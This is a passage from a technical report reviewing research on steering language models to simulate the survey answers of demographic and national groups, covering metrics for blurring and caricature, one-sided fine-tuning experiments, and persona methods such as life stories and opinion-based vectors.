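A perfect match would be 1. Persona prompting scored somewhat higher than fine-tuning, the opposite of their ranking on distributions, but both were very far below the human ceiling. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompting rose to 0.240 and the fine-tuned variants fell to −0.018.

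These correlations show whether groups, not individuals, that are more religious than average are also, for example, more respectful of authority. With only ten groups, a few badly simulated ones can distort the pattern, and the result comes from a single small model. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that simulated people are too consistent, since a simulation can produce strong correlations between the wrong pairs of questions.

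### Differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure made specifically to detect caricature and blurring between countries. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions, giving each country equal weight. Cultural divergence (CD) measures how far the countries lie from that average:

**CD = average over all questions and countries of JS(country's distribution, average distribution)**

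**CDP = CD among simulated people ÷ CD among real people**

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A cultural divergence preservation (CDP) of 100 percent means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. They differ less if CDP is lower and more if it is higher. Chae and colleagues call a CDP below 100 percent flattening, but it is blurring as this report uses the term.

To check that CDP responds correctly, the researchers took the real distributions of six countries' answers to six World Values Survey questions and moved them towards or away from the average by known amounts. Moving every country 20 percent of the way to the average reduced CDP to 62 percent, and increasing every country's distance from the average by half raised it to 254 percent. CDP changes roughly with the square of the differences (0.8² is 0.64 and 1.5² is 2.25), so a value of 25 percent means that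 countries differ about half as much as they should, not a quarter as much.

They then tested three kinds of persona on four open models, with 300 simulated people per country. Cultural prompting gave every simulated person the same short description, an average human being born and living in the country. The second method took one-line character sketches from a public collection, placed each character in the country and expanded the sketch into a profile. The third, modelled on a system called DeepPersona, gave each person a long list of traits, including occupation, personality, religion and hobbies. For Qwen3.5-27B on the World Values Survey questions, the results were:

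| Persona method | Error for each country (JS divergence) | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | 0.247 | 439% |
| Expanded character sketches | 0.123 | 61% |
| DeepPersona-style traits | 0.085 | 27% |

The method that fitted each country best often erased most of the difference between countries. Chae and colleagues compared the methods eight times, testing each of the four models on the survey questions and on a 50-item personality test in three countries. The DeepPersona-style method had the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six comparisons and the lowest CDP in all eight, between 14 and 59 percent. Cultural prompting exaggerated the differences in all eight, with CDP values from 184 to 501 percent.

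This happens because, on most questions, these countries differ from one another much less than the simulations differ from the real answers. A simulation that gave all six countries the average of their real distributions would have an error of only 0.022, about a quarter of the best method's error in the table and 9 percent of the median error in all the tests on these questions. A method can therefore score much better by producing a realistic spread of answers within each country, with almost no penalty for making the countries identical.

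The DeepPersona-style method does something close to this. It draws people's traits from the same list whatever their country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans have the same mix of religions and political leanings. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this design may cause part of the blurring. Drawing religion and politics from each country's real population might preserve the differences much better, so the result is a reason for caution about this way of making personas, not about detailed personas in general.

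The high CDP values for cultural prompting also need careful interpretation, because CDP depends on variety within countries as well as differences between them. For the invented groups, CDP is correctly low for the blurred simulation (23 percent) and high for the caricature (196 percent). But it is also high for the flattened simulation (164 percent), where the difference between the averages is exactly right, because narrower distributions overlap less, which raises CDP. Cultural prompting gave 300 simulated people an identical description, which makes narrow distributions likely, so some of the apparent caricature may be flattening.

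CDP also doesn't measure the direction of differences. If a simulation swapped the answers of groups A and B, CDP would be 100 percent, although the alignment score would be only 0.67 for each group. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest also checking whether simulated countries come in the same order as real ones. They advise against using CDP as a general quality score, and it is meaningful only alongside a measure of fit for each country.

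### Stereotypes in written answers

Multiple-choice answers can't show how a model reasons or talks when it plays a member of a group. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) checks free text for caricature using two criteria, individuation and exaggeration. *Shachi* (2025), which replicates the test with 15 personas, describes individuation as whether a reader or program could tell the persona's text from a default persona's, and exaggeration as how much the text amplifies features that link the persona to the topic. Text that can't be distinguished from the default can't be a caricature, because nothing in it identifies the group, but distinguishable text may still be a fair portrait. The exaggeration score is used to separate fair portraits from caricatures.

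Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's personas from political and marginalised groups were highly susceptible to caricature, as were general, uncontroversial topics. The result for topics makes sense because if a question about an everyday subject has little to do with a person's identity, the model has only the group label to work with. An answer that keeps returning to that label is almost by definition a caricature. The scores don't include answers from real members of the groups, so they don't measure how often such people would mention their identity.

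*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) makes that comparison using 3,200 Americans and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The study covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source and tested whether the models' answers were more like the members' own answers or the outsiders' imitations.

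They used six measures of similarity, some based on wording, some on numerical representations of meaning, and some on a coded version of the answers. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to belong to the group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two other questions, on topics such as immigration where identity is relevant but doesn't define the answer, gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to the imitations in 32 of these for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but in only 15 for White people.

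For example, in one answer about immigration given as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, as if poor sight were the main influence on the person's view of immigration policy.

Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the training data. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer is often not blind. They suggest the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders mention more than members do, which could explain the result for White people, who seldom remark on their own race. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it. They found no resemblance on tasks that gave identity little room to affect the answer, such as judging whether a message was toxic. The comparisons for each identity share answers, so the 23 confirmations out of 24 are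 not independent.

This error is separate from the three defined at the start. A model could reproduce the right average difference and the right amount of variety while giving every simulated person an outsider's reasons for their views. Neither variance nor any other measure based only on which option a person chose can detect this error.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the four models flatten groups, based on several measures of variety, including the share of distinct wording and the number of different coded answers. They attribute this to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which they say rewards a model for producing the likelier text. This explanation is questionable, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. For group A, a model that matched the true 40/30/20/10 split would have an average loss of 1.85 bits per answer,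 while one that concentrated on the most common option with 85/5/5/5 would have a loss of 2.69 bits. In Jang and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2, post-training worsened the mismatch between requested and produced distributions, which suggests that the later stages of training are a more likely cause of much of the flattening.

### Why studies disagree about flattening

Chen and colleagues write that models over-determine demographics and do not flatten them, whereas Wang and colleagues put flattening in their title. The two results are compatible because the papers use the word differently. Chen and colleagues use it to mean the loss of differences between groups, or blurring, and they found that models exaggerate these differences. Wang and colleagues use it to mean the loss of differences within a group, including those between subgroups such as Black and white women.

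Chen and colleagues' index rises when variety within groups falls, as the flattened simulation of groups A and B showed. Their evidence against blurring is good, but it doesn't show how much flattening occurred. Bang and colleagues measured the gaps between parties separately from the variety within them, and found that the gaps were exaggerated and the variety reduced. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* also found less variety under persona prompting than in the unsteered model, but the fine-tuned variants often had more variety than real people.

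The ambiguity also affects how researchers cite older work. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare simulated survey answers with real ones in detail. Chae and colleagues cite them as evidence that simulated answers lose diversity within groups, while Chen and colleagues cite them for the broader claim that simulated answers misrepresent variation in the population and its subgroups. Bang and colleagues list them among studies in which simulated samples have too little variance and "flatten or caricature groups".

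Studies can disagree even when they both measure differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences between countries, while Chae and colleagues found severely reduced ones with their most detailed personas. The prompts probably explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave the model a short profile in which the country was one of five traits, and Chae and colleagues' shortest prompt, which named only the country, also produced exaggerated differences. The differences shrank most when the prompt added some two dozen traits unrelated to the country. The same model can therefore exaggerate or reduce differences between countries depending on the persona prompt, so a finding of either kind needs to specify the prompt as well as the model.

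## Finding out why steering fails

A mismatch between a model's steered answers and a group's answers doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a member of group B, whose most common answer is option 4, and the model chooses option 1. The model may be unable to identify option 4 as the answer that fits group B's views. It may be able to identify it but still give another answer, for example because its developer trained it not to express certain opinions. Or training may have made option 1 so likely that no ordinary prompt changes the answer. Telling the model more about group B would help in the first case but probably not in the other two.

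### A controlled test of one-sided training

Dierking and colleagues deliberately caused steering failures to watch them develop. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends, or poles, of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

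For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, making 12 runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to copy the target pole's answers. They also trained Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewarding answers according to a reward model fitted to simulated preferences. For GPT-4.1 mini, they also used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

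They ran three tests at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). In the default test, they used a neutral prompt and counted how often the model gave the trained pole's answer the higher probability. In the steering test, they stated a principle, such as giving priority to personal choice, and told the model to follow it even against its own recommendation. In the recognition test, they gave the same principle, question and options, but asked which option fitted the principle and told the model that its own preference didn't matter. They averaged the results of each test over both orders of the options.

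A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer for both poles, and as recognised only if it identified the matching answer for both. A model that guessed independently each time would pass 25 percent of questions, while one that chose the same option for both poles would pass none, even though half its choices would be right. A score far below 25 percent therefore suggests that the model tends to repeat one answer for both poles rather than guess.

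These are the results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, including a later repair called recognition tuning:

| | Trained pole chosen by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition tuning | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The 50 percent follows from averaging one run towards each pole. The default changed first, and early in the first pass through the data the models chose the trained pole on nearly every question. Steerability fell to 27 percent after 48 updates and to under 1 percent after 1,314. The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training never covered, so the models had learned a general preference and not just a list of answers.

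### How a small reward gap becomes a dominant default

Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises a model's expected reward but penalises it for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, the result is:

**trained probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(β × reward of y) ÷ Z**

Here y is an answer, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty. With only two answers, Z cancels out:

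**trained odds = starting odds × exp(β × Δ)**

Δ is the difference between the two rewards. Because it sits in the exponent, a small gap can have a very large effect. If the starting model gives each answer 50 percent, the better-rewarded answer ends up with these probabilities:

| β | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 73% |
| 50 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.99% |
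| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Default collapse can develop in this way from a modest majority. Dierking and colleagues fitted some reward models to preferences in which three quarters of the labels favoured one pole and a quarter favoured the other. These models still gave the majority's answer a higher reward on nearly every question. At β = 1,000, the trained default favoured the majority's pole on 93 percent of questions, about the same as the 92 percent when the labels were unanimous.

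With 45 percent dissent, the default reached only 70 percent, which the formula may explain. At this β, even a gap of 0.01 produces near certainty, so the outcome depends mostly on which answer the reward model scores higher. These reward models scored the majority's answer higher on only about two thirds of the test questions. Where they scored the minority's answer higher, training would have amplified that answer instead.

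A developer could limit the effect by adding a second penalty, for straying from a target mix of views. For two views, the odds then approach the target odds times exp(η × Δ) as β grows, where a smaller η means a stronger second penalty. With an even target, η = 1 and a gap Δ of 0.10, the favoured view would never exceed about 52 percent. In two trial runs, a practical version of this method moved the models' written answers closer to the target mix, but not all the way. Whether it also preserves steerability is an open question.

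The formula applies to one prompt at a time. It explains why answers to neutral prompts become one-sided, but steering fails only if the same shift also occurs on prompts that ask for the other view. Suppose that, before training, an instruction gives the requested answer a probability of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. If training divides those odds by 148, as in the table's 99.3 percent case, the probability falls to 11 percent. Without the instruction, it would be 0.7 percent. The instruction changes the odds as much as before, but a test that records only the more likely option would show complete failure.

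Models with equally one-sided defaults can differ greatly in how well they follow instructions to take the other side. With direct preference optimisation, the default collapsed almost completely at every β tested, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80 percent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 percent at β = 20.

The reinforcement learning runs fit this account less well. Another language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well the models followed steering instructions when they answered in their own words. A 4 means they ignored the instruction. The untrained model scored 6.28. Training with β = 10 reduced this to 4.31, but β = 1,000 reduced it only to 5.38, although stronger pressure should have done more damage. At β = 10, the answer letters also received only 13 percent of the probability in the multiple-choice test. Those runs seem to have damaged the model in ways that have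 little to do with its opinions.

### Does steering fail because recognition fails?

Dierking and colleagues distinguish "can't" failures, where the model doesn't recognise the matching answer, from "won't" failures, where it recognises the answer but doesn't give it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the answer, and "won't" failures were a small share.

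They then trained the one-sided Llama models further, using only recognition questions with correct answers for both poles. This recognition tuning included no steering prompts, but it raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90 percent. In ten of the 12 models, the default answer still matched the model's original pole on at least 92 percent of questions. The clearest exception was a model originally trained to favour traditions and present benefits over future rewards, whose rate fell to 35 percent.

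The repair shows that a model can keep a strong default and still be steerable, but it is weaker evidence that lost recognition caused the steering failures. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so the improvement may partly be transfer between similar tasks. In addition, the correct answer to half of the recognition questions is the one that one-sided training had suppressed. Recognition tuning therefore teaches a model to choose between two options according to a stated principle, which is most of what the steering test requires. A stricter experiment would tune recognition on one dimension and test steering on another.

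The recognition score of 11 percent also looks more like the result of a dominant answer than of lost understanding. It is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often picked the same option whichever principle the prompt stated. After 1,314 updates, the Llama models chose the trained pole's option on almost every question, even when instructed to take the opposite view. When the researchers removed the options and gave the same instruction, the models' written answers scored 4.89 on average, slightly on the side of the requested view. The models could hardly have argued for that view if they no longer knew what it recommended. Steerability did fall, from a score of 6.28 before training, but by much less than the multiple-choice result suggests.

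Even before training, the Llama model did not always need to recognise the matching answers to be steered. It could be steered on 88 percent of questions but recognised the matching answers on only 76 percent, so it could be steered on at least half of the questions where it failed to recognise them.

### The same test on Pew questions

The gap is much wider on political questions. Dierking and colleagues reduced the answers to Pew questions to two opposing categories and kept the 719 questions on which more than 65 percent of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65 percent of very conservative Republicans took the other. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning with these questions, training one model towards each group, and tested both models on 374 questions held back from training.

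| | Default answers | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% liberal | 46% | 13% |
| After one-sided training | 93% from the trained group | 31% | 33% |
| After recognition tuning | 90% from the trained group | 66% | 64% |

The untrained model could be steered on 46 percent of questions but recognised the groups' answers on only 13 percent. So on at least 33 percent of all questions, more than two thirds of the questions where it could be steered, it gave both groups' answers on request but failed to identify them in the recognition test. One-sided training then raised recognition by 20 points and lowered steerability by 15. If steering failed because recognition failed, both scores should have fallen, as they did on CDEval.

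A recognition score of 13 percent is again below chance. The model may have given its own answer instead of the stated group's, despite the instruction not to. The result was similar on 97 questions that divide atheists from Protestants. The untrained model scored 14 percent on recognition and could be steered on 42 percent of the test questions, though its default answers were split almost evenly between the two groups. The same explanation could still hold, because a model can have a firm answer to every question and agree with each group half the time. The religious results come from only 50 test questions, so each question changes a score by two percentage points.

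Recognition tuning helped again. On politics, it raised steerability to 66 percent, which is higher than before any training but well short of the 95 percent on CDEval. This makes it a promising repair, but the Pew results do not support the explanation that political steering fails because the model can't recognise a group's answer. They fit better with the idea that recognition tuning makes a model give more weight to whichever view the prompt states.

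These scores are not comparable with alignment scores, because a model passes by favouring each group's majority answer. It could score 100 percent while leaving out a minority of up to 35 percent in each group. The training was also deliberately artificial, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim to describe released models. They ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

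### What a persona changes inside a model

A model's answers alone can't show whether a persona changes how the model processes a question or only the words it produces. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) looked for changes inside eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as positions in a space. The study recorded positions for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes between opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard. It did this with no system prompt, with a prompt to respond as a helpful AI assistant, and with one-sentence prompts to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

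With no system prompt, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" in Llama 3.1 8B had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The personas also changed relations that are less obviously political. For instance, the conservative persona brought "hard" closer to "strong" and "good".

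The differences between the two personas were similar in all eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. They also had a correlation of 0.64 with the differences between simple word models that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether these relations affect a model's output. They pushed Llama's internal state along one axis and measured how its judgements of words changed on another. Under the liberal persona, these side effects correlated at 0.59 with the relations between that persona's own axes and at 0.44 with the relations between the conservative persona's axes. Under the conservative persona, the correlations were 0.74 for its own axes and 0.57 for the liberal persona's. A persona prompt therefore changes more than surface wording. The size of the change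 is less certain, because they measured it at the last token before the answer, where the model may already be computing its answer. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave nearly the same pattern of differences between the axes, but the differences were about half as large.

The study also includes an example of incomplete steering. The researchers trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether a statement was true, using uncontroversial facts and no persona. Under the conservative persona, the classifiers rated typical liberal claims as probably false, but they still rated many conservative claims as false too. The model also rarely denied climate change in its answers. If the model had adopted the conservative position internally but withheld it from its answers, the classifiers should have rated the conservative claims as true. This is only weak evidence against a "won't"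 failure, because the study's main warning is that such classifiers can become unreliable when a model adopts a persona.

The study did not compare the personas with survey respondents, so none of this shows that they match real voters. Their resemblance to partisan media may even be part of the problem, since a persona built on the writing of committed partisans could exaggerate the differences between the parties.

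### Base models and post-trained models

If ordinary post-training makes models harder to steer, base models should follow a described viewpoint better than their post-trained versions do. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this with base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models read a task description and some examples, often one person's earlier answers, and predicted the next answer. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7, even though the researchers used the best of three prompt formats for it. On tests of general ability, the instruction-tuned versions were better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The loss was therefore largely confined to tasks that required adapting to new information, such as a person's tastes.

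The results for predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey suggest what kind of loss this is. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's real answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Loss, base | Loss, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
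| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Accuracy hardly changed after instruction tuning, but Gemma's and Qwen's losses more than doubled. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22 percent for the person's answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2 percent. The instruction-tuned models gave far too little probability to every answer except the one they rated most likely. This looks like answer dominance rather than an inability to use the examples.

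Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning creates strong expectations that examples can't override, or that it includes too many tasks with a single correct answer, but they did not test either explanation. Base models are also awkward to use because, given only a description and no examples, they put about half of their probability on text that wasn't a valid answer.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on named groups instead of individuals. The 23 models, including 11 matched pairs, rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with or without a description of the person rating it. The researchers scored these ratings against those of real groups, using the same formula as the alignment score. On average across all groups, the description made little difference to instruction-tuned models. But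 it moved their ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

Base models did not show this asymmetry, and the researchers suggest instruction tuning as a possible source. Because the score favours more even predictions, they also checked their group comparisons by counting how often a model chose a group's most common rating. The study covers judgements of texts, so the pattern may not hold for opinion surveys. But it does show a kind of failure that the one-sided training experiments could not. If naming a group moves a model's answers away from that group's, the model is responding to the name but associating the wrong judgements with it, rather than staying stuck on its default.

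### A diagnostic order

An auditor can look for the cause in stages, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Check the measurement, with the same option-order and free-text checks as for default answers. If it argues for the requested view but never picks the matching option, much of the failure lies in the format.

2. Ask for opposing views on the same question, and compare the probabilities with the default. If the requested answer becomes much likelier but still loses, the instruction is working against a dominant answer. If nothing changes, the model is ignoring the instruction or can't apply it. If the requested answer becomes less likely, the model probably has a false idea of the group.

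3. Test recognition with wording unlike the steering prompt's, and score each view separately. A joint score can't distinguish the patterns below.

| Recognition result | Likely cause when steering fails |
|---|---|
| Right for both views | The model can tell which answer fits but doesn't give it |
| Right only for the view that matches the default | A dominant answer is affecting the recognition test too |
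| Near 50 percent for each view | The model can't tell which answer fits |

If steering succeeds where recognition fails, as it often did on the Pew questions, then steering on those questions doesn't require recognition, and the auditor should check the recognition test itself. When the target is a group's distribution of answers, the auditor should also check the percentages the model states.

4. Replace the group's name with a description of what its members believe. If this works, the model could follow the instruction but lacked the right information about the group. If it doesn't, and the model passed the recognition test, a dominant answer or a trained reluctance is more likely. A refusal or disclaimer in the free-text answers points to reluctance.

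5. If the model's weights are available, run the same tests on its base version. A base model that steers well suggests that post-training caused the failure. The auditor can then try recognition tuning on one topic and test steering on another. An improvement that carries over to the new topic, with differently worded prompts, would be much better evidence of a repair than one confined to the questions and format used in training.

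## Stronger steering: examples, life stories and training on survey data

A one-line persona tells a model very little about a group, so a model whose answers don't match the group's might still represent it well after a fuller description or some training. A good result can also mislead when the prompt contains the answer. If a prompt states that group B answered a question 10/20/30/40 and then asks for the group's distribution, the model will probably score 1, but so would a program that copied the numbers.

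Most methods fall between these extremes, supplying some data and leaving the model to infer the rest. The more data a method supplies, the weaker a good score is as evidence of what the model could do without that data.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| One-line persona | The group's name |
| Life story | A biography, usually one that a model wrote |
| Few-shot examples | The group's real answers to a few similar questions |
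| Latent-Predisposition Personas | Invented personal leanings, with a later adjustment to each party's real answers |
| Opinion-based persona | A summary of one person's answers to many questions |
| Interview-based agent | An interview with a real person |
| Fine-tuning on surveys | Thousands of real answers, during training |

### Life stories

A generated life story makes a persona more specific without adding any data about opinions. Bang and colleagues tested several kinds, including a version of Anthology, a method from Moon and colleagues (2024). In Anthology, a model answers "Tell me about yourself" many times, with a different life story each time. It then fills in a demographic questionnaire as each narrator, and a program pairs each story with a real respondent with similar traits. When the model takes the survey, the prompt contains only the story.

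Moon and colleagues used base models. Bang and colleagues had no base versions of their models, and the instruction-tuned versions described themselves as AIs, so they asked for the voice of a random American adult. On the General Social Survey, after an adjustment to the whole public's answers, their version produced a gap between Democrats and Republicans about half its real size with both Qwen and Gemma. Plain demographic profiles produced a gap 1.2 times its real size with Qwen and 1.5 times with Gemma. Moon and colleagues' original method might do better than this version.

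They also had the model write a life story to fit each respondent's traits and kept the traits in the prompt. With Qwen, this brought the correlations between opinions on unrelated topics, which are usually too strong in simulations, almost to the human level. But the answers also became less consistent. Test-retest reliability measures how well a person's answers agree when the same questions come up again:

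**reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within a person)**

The variance between people is the variance of their average answers, and the variance within a person is that of their repeated answers. There are two ways to simulate group A's 40/30/20/10 distribution. In the first, every member draws a new answer from that distribution each time. In the second, 40 percent of members always choose option 1, 30 percent always choose option 2, and so on. Both simulations have an alignment score of 1, but the reliability is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

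Random variation in people's answers also weakens correlations. If two questions have the same reliability and their random variation is independent, the observed correlation between them equals the correlation between people's steady views multiplied by the reliability. If steady views correlate at 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.42 at a reliability of 0.7 and 0.21 at a reliability of 0.35.

The table shows Qwen's results on the CEK survey after Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to match each party's real distribution. The correlation error is the distance between the simulated and real correlations across all pairs of questions. The other two columns show the ratio of the simulated value to the human value.

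| Persona or remedy | Correlation error | Correlation between topics | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 1.65 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to allow mixed views | 1.52 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Generated life story | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

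Across the remedies, reliability was 33 to 59 percent of the human level. It was already 52 percent with the plain profile, so the remedies mostly worsened an existing problem. If a pollster surveyed these simulated people twice, their opinions would change about twice as much as those of real people. When the researchers made the life-story personas answer as consistently as people do, the correlation error rose from 1.46 to 2.29, which suggests that random answers produced much of the improvement.

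This result doesn't hold for every model. The remedies tried on Gemma kept 61 to 98 percent of human reliability on the same survey, and for every type of persona, GPT-6.1 Sol was at least as consistent as people. Bang and colleagues conclude that the open models' token probabilities cause the problem.

### Examples of the group's real answers

Few-shot steering gives the model data about the group's opinions. Meister and colleagues added the group's real answer distributions for five questions to a persona prompt, choosing the five most similar to the question they were about to ask. When the models responded with sequences of 30 answers, the examples significantly reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5.

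The examples also greatly reduced simulated Democrats' exaggerated interest in books. Some failures under a persona prompt therefore occur because the model lacks information that a few numbers can supply.

Crowd workers' estimates also improved when they saw the examples, so using the examples takes no special knowledge of the group. Meister and colleagues compared the models with a uniform guess and with a guess that put everything on the most common answer, but neither baseline uses the five examples. When the questions share an answer scale, a better baseline is the average of the five example distributions. If group B's average was 15/20/30/35, repeating it for a new question with a real distribution of 10/20/30/40 would score 0.95, so a model that also scored 0.95 would have added nothing beyond the average.

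Few-shot steering requires survey data on closely related questions. It also describes the group one question at a time, so it can't show which opinions occur together in the same person.

### Latent-Predisposition Personas

Bang and colleagues designed Latent-Predisposition Personas to make simulated people differ from each other in lasting ways. The method has six steps:

1. Start with a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.
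2. Draw a level of political engagement at random: high for 25 percent of people, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent. The prompt describes it in a sentence, such as "You rarely follow politics."
3. Rate six values, including tradition, security and personal success, as not very, somewhat or very important to the person. These ratings are also random.
4. For each topic in the survey, draw how far the person departs from others with similar politics. The prompt might describe somebody as "somewhat more conservative" on climate and "noticeably more liberal" on taxes. Highly engaged people get no departures. People with medium engagement get one on about half of the topics, and people with low engagement on about four fifths.
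5. Read the token probabilities and sharpen them, which makes the likeliest answer likelier still. At the setting the researchers chose, 40/30/20/10 becomes about 86/13/1/0.
6. Shift the answers up or down the scale until each party's total matches its real distribution, while keeping simulated people in the same order.

Step 4 ties departures from the party line to political engagement because ideological consistency is found mainly among people who follow politics closely. All of a person's invented traits stay the same from one question to the next, so their departures are stable.

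With Qwen on CEK, the new personas raised reliability to 95 percent of the human level, and correlations between topics were 1.10 times as strong as among people. Their correlation error was 1.68, no better than the life stories' 1.46. When all methods were compared at 90 percent of human reliability, the new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of two models and three surveys. For Qwen on CEK, their error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. The advantage was clear on CEK and the General Social Survey but uncertain on HM, the spending survey.

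The personas are unrealistic in some respects. Gemma's personas crossed the midpoint of the scale in only 0.4 percent of repeated answers, compared with 8.1 percent for people. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each stated departure to every question on the topic. When its answers matched each party's totals, its correlation error was higher with these personas than with another persona method (2.22 against 1.91). The personas also reacted too strongly to news stories. Stories on a topic moved real people's support for spending on it by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved support by 0.39 to 0.48 among Qwen's new personas and by 0.64 among its plain profiles.

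Step 6 forces the close match with each party's distribution, so the match is not evidence about the model. The researcher also has to name every topic. When Bang and colleagues stated departures for only three of CEK's five topics, the other two stayed as strongly correlated with the rest as they were under plain profiles.

### Personas built from opinions and interviews

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, defined people by their answers instead of their demographics. They used collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems. It represents each of OpinionQA's respondents and each question by a list of 16 numbers (a vector) and adjusts the numbers until

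**person's vector · question's vector ≈ person's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A small network then turned a person's vector into an input placed before the question. The researchers trained this network on real answers and left the language model unchanged.

They tested four small models on answers held back from training. The table shows the percentage of individual answers each model predicted correctly.

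| Model | 13 traits in prompt | Five of the person's answers in prompt | Average vector of the person's party | Person's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 33.4 | 33.8 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 34.3 | 30.4 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 31.9 | 39.3 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 38.4 | 38.0 | 52.9 | 60.8 |

Li and colleagues report relative improvements of 57 to 77 percent over the best prompt, an absolute gain of 22 to 26 percentage points. Most of this gain has little to do with information about the individual. Accuracy was still 52 to 53 percent when the researchers replaced a person's vector with the average for their income group. The training had taught the models how Americans answer these questions, which no prompt in the comparison did.

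The study also grouped people into six clusters with similar opinions. Using a cluster's average vector beat using the party's average by 0.1 to 1.4 points, so the clusters were hardly more informative than party labels. Using a person's own vector added another 4 to 7 points over the cluster average.

An interview-based agent uses richer data about one person, because its prompt contains what that person told an interviewer. Bang and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2026) as finding that such agents are more faithful. The method requires interviewing every person in the simulation. If the interview and the survey cover the same topic, the model may only need to find the answer in the transcript. People don't always give the same answer when asked again, so a fair comparison also needs to treat each person's own consistency as the ceiling for the agent's accuracy.

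### Fine-tuning on survey data

Fine-tuning can use far more survey answers than fit in a prompt. Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on large survey collections to predict distributions of opinion. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* that training one model on all groups together can average out real differences between them.

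Their own results on the World Values Survey show another risk. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. The distances are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

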